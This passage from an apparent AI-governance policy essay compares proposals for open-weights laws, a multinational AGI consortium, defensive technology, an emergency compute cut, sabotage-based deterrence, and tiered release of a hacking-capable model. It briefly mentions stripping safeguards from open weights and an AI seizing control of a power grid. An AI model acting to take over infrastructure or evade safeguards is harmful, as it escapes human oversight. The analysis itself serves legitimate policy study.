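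Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, would combine openness and slowing in almost the opposite way. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), he asks Amodei to support a law that would make companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Companies would then earn less from each model, so they would have less reason and less money to train the next one. The law would exempt internal models, which is a serious weakness because firms could keep their best systems for their own research, giving their leaders exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If firms did release their frontier models, anyone could remove the safeguards from each one on the day it came out.

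### One joint project

Several governments could instead build advanced AI together and forbid anyone else to build it. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such an arrangement, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its members would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development outside the consortium and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still build AI for narrower purposes.

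A project without competitors could take all the time it needed for safety, protect its weights at one well-guarded site, and make every important decision jointly. Suppose five governments must decide whether to take a dangerous step, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The table shows how their decision rule affects the result, assuming each government also has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking a safe step dangerous.

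| Rule | Chance of taking a dangerous step | Chance of taking a safe step |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government can act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does very well here, but the five governments would probably not err independently, because they would all rely on the same scientists. A unanimity rule would often leave the project unable to act, which amounts to a pause.

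The joint project would concentrate power more than any other proposal. If three governments controlled the vote, they could direct the only superintelligence. A project run by one state would have even fewer checks, and Barnett and Scher rated most of the risks of an American project as high. Supporters can answer that several governments watching one another are harder to corrupt than one chief executive. The vote would protect everyone else only if no government could copy the system and use it secretly.

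The hardest part of a joint AI project might be getting countries to join. In 1946 the United States offered to put nuclear weapons under an international authority, but planned to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested a bomb in 1949. China might have similar doubts about an American proposal on AI. The United States would also have to share knowledge that it now treats as a military advantage.

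### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather change which technologies arrive first. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", which means accelerating defensive and decentralised technologies, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses and software that programmers can prove to be free of certain flaws. These protect people without giving anyone power over others.

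Some of these defences work even if they are imperfect and nobody knows in advance which virus an attacker will choose. If each person with a disease infects three others, an outbreak stops growing once defences cut transmission by more than two thirds. Suppose air filters prevent 40% of infections and early detection prevents half of the rest. Each patient then infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 other people on average, so the outbreak dies out.

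Buterin also opposes plans for a careful minority to race ahead. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) answers Scott Alexander, who had criticised the idea that worried employees should leave frontier firms at once and warn the public. Alexander wanted to preserve what he calls "plan C", which combines concentrated development with a late pause. Under this plan, the companies that care most about safety would build as large a lead as possible, stop together just before AI became extremely dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

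Buterin bases his objection on Alexander's earlier praise for *asymmetric weapons*, such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. He argues that plan C lacks this property, because any group that thinks itself good can use the same reasoning to seek a lead over everyone else. He thinks it works the same way as openly nationalistic plans to win the race, despite its wiser tone. This is a strong moral objection, but it does not show that another plan would be safer if less careful companies are already racing. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his views.

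His defensive approach supports dispersed power and early benefits, and it would be worth pursuing under any of the three options. It prevents catastrophe only if the defences are in place before dangerous models spread. Otherwise, the result is the same as ordinary open diffusion. Installing air filters in a country's schools and offices could take a decade, and filters would not help against an AI that had taken control of the electricity grid.

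As a partial answer to this, Buterin suggested in January 2025 building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. Those bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so nobody could use the mechanism to disable a rival's chips and keep their own running. The plan therefore includes a pause as a last resort, which would need the same chip tracking and cooperation between rival states.

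### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think rival states will trust one another enough for a joint project or a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The rivals might start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks against data centres or their power supplies, and finally threaten to bomb them.

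If this worked, it would stop any state from racing to superintelligence, and it would not require an agreement or an international enforcement agency. Ordinary AI development could continue, so many benefits would still come early. Power would stay divided among the strongest states but would not spread much further, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep most people from getting advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models. Within each country, their plan looks much like concentrated development.

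Sabotage is only a good deterrent if states can recognise an attempt at dominance, and much of the evidence is ambiguous. A large training run for a medical model may look the same from outside as one for a weapon. Suppose one large project in fifty is a real attempt at dominance, and spies identify 90% of those but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless projects. For every thousand projects, they would identify 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and wrongly accuse 98 others, so about 84% of alarms would be false. A state that responded to each alarm with a missile would probably start a war over a harmless project, but one that waited for certainty might act too late.

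Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce this danger by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities. Starting with small, reversible sabotage would also make a false alarm less harmful. But these measures need much of the cooperation that the strategy is supposed to make unnecessary. Better algorithms would make the problem worse, because a project that needs fewer chips is harder to detect and sabotage.

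### A model that is dangerous in one field

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a new model that is about four months behind the best closed ones. Tests show that it can find and exploit serious flaws in common software about as well as GLM-5.3 can. It gives people no significant help in biology beyond what existing tools provide. The table shows how each rule would apply to this model, with details filled in where a proposal leaves them out.

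| Rule | What the developer would do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No shared rule | Publish at once, or after a delay of its choice | The developer |
| Release by tested risk | Give the weights only to vetted researchers, and publish them later if the risk falls | Safety institutes, if the law makes their thresholds binding |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Share the model for up to 30 days, then publish it or not | The developer |
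| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | Keep the weights private if the model counts as frontier-class and fails | The testing body |
| Regulated source | Share the model with approved organisations only | The approving body |
| Public research institutions | Let independent experts study the model, then consider their advice | The developer, unless the experts have legal powers |
| Frontier-only halt | Publish, because the model is below the frontier | The legislators who set the limit |
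| Joint project | Publish if the model counts as narrow AI, otherwise stop work on it | The member governments |
| Defensive technology | Help software makers repair their products first, then publish | The developer, perhaps with software makers |
| Threat of sabotage | Keep the weights secure so that terrorists cannot get them | The developer's government, under pressure from rivals |

The good result in biology makes a limited difference because a developer cannot publish only the safe part of a model. The same weights contain its knowledge of biology and its hacking skills. The result does make a delay more useful, since programmers can repair software in weeks, while new vaccines take much longer.

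Suppose software makers get the model at once, and repairs and updates take as long as in the earlier Mythos Preview example. If the developer waits until only 5% of customers remain exposed, it must hold the weights back for about 175 days. A two-week delay, like the one Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, would end a month before the repairs were ready.

During those 175 days, another open developer may well publish an equally good model, in which case the first developer's restraint will achieve much less. Tiered release therefore works only if the rule applies to every developer close behind. A developer that follows a voluntary rule also loses users to its rival.

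The choice of approved users matters too. The programmer antirez points out that volunteers who maintain open-source software find fewer flaws without access to the restricted security programmes. Meanwhile, attackers can train open models to get better at hacking. If only large companies received the new model at first, much of the software they depend on would stay unrepaired.

Under Hassabis's plan, the rules might not cover the model at all. If the testing body defined frontier-class models by general benchmarks, a model trained mainly for hacking could score too low to count. The body could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, so that a high score in hacking alone would require a test. The exemption meant to protect small developers would then cover fewer of them, leaving out some who make tools for defenders.
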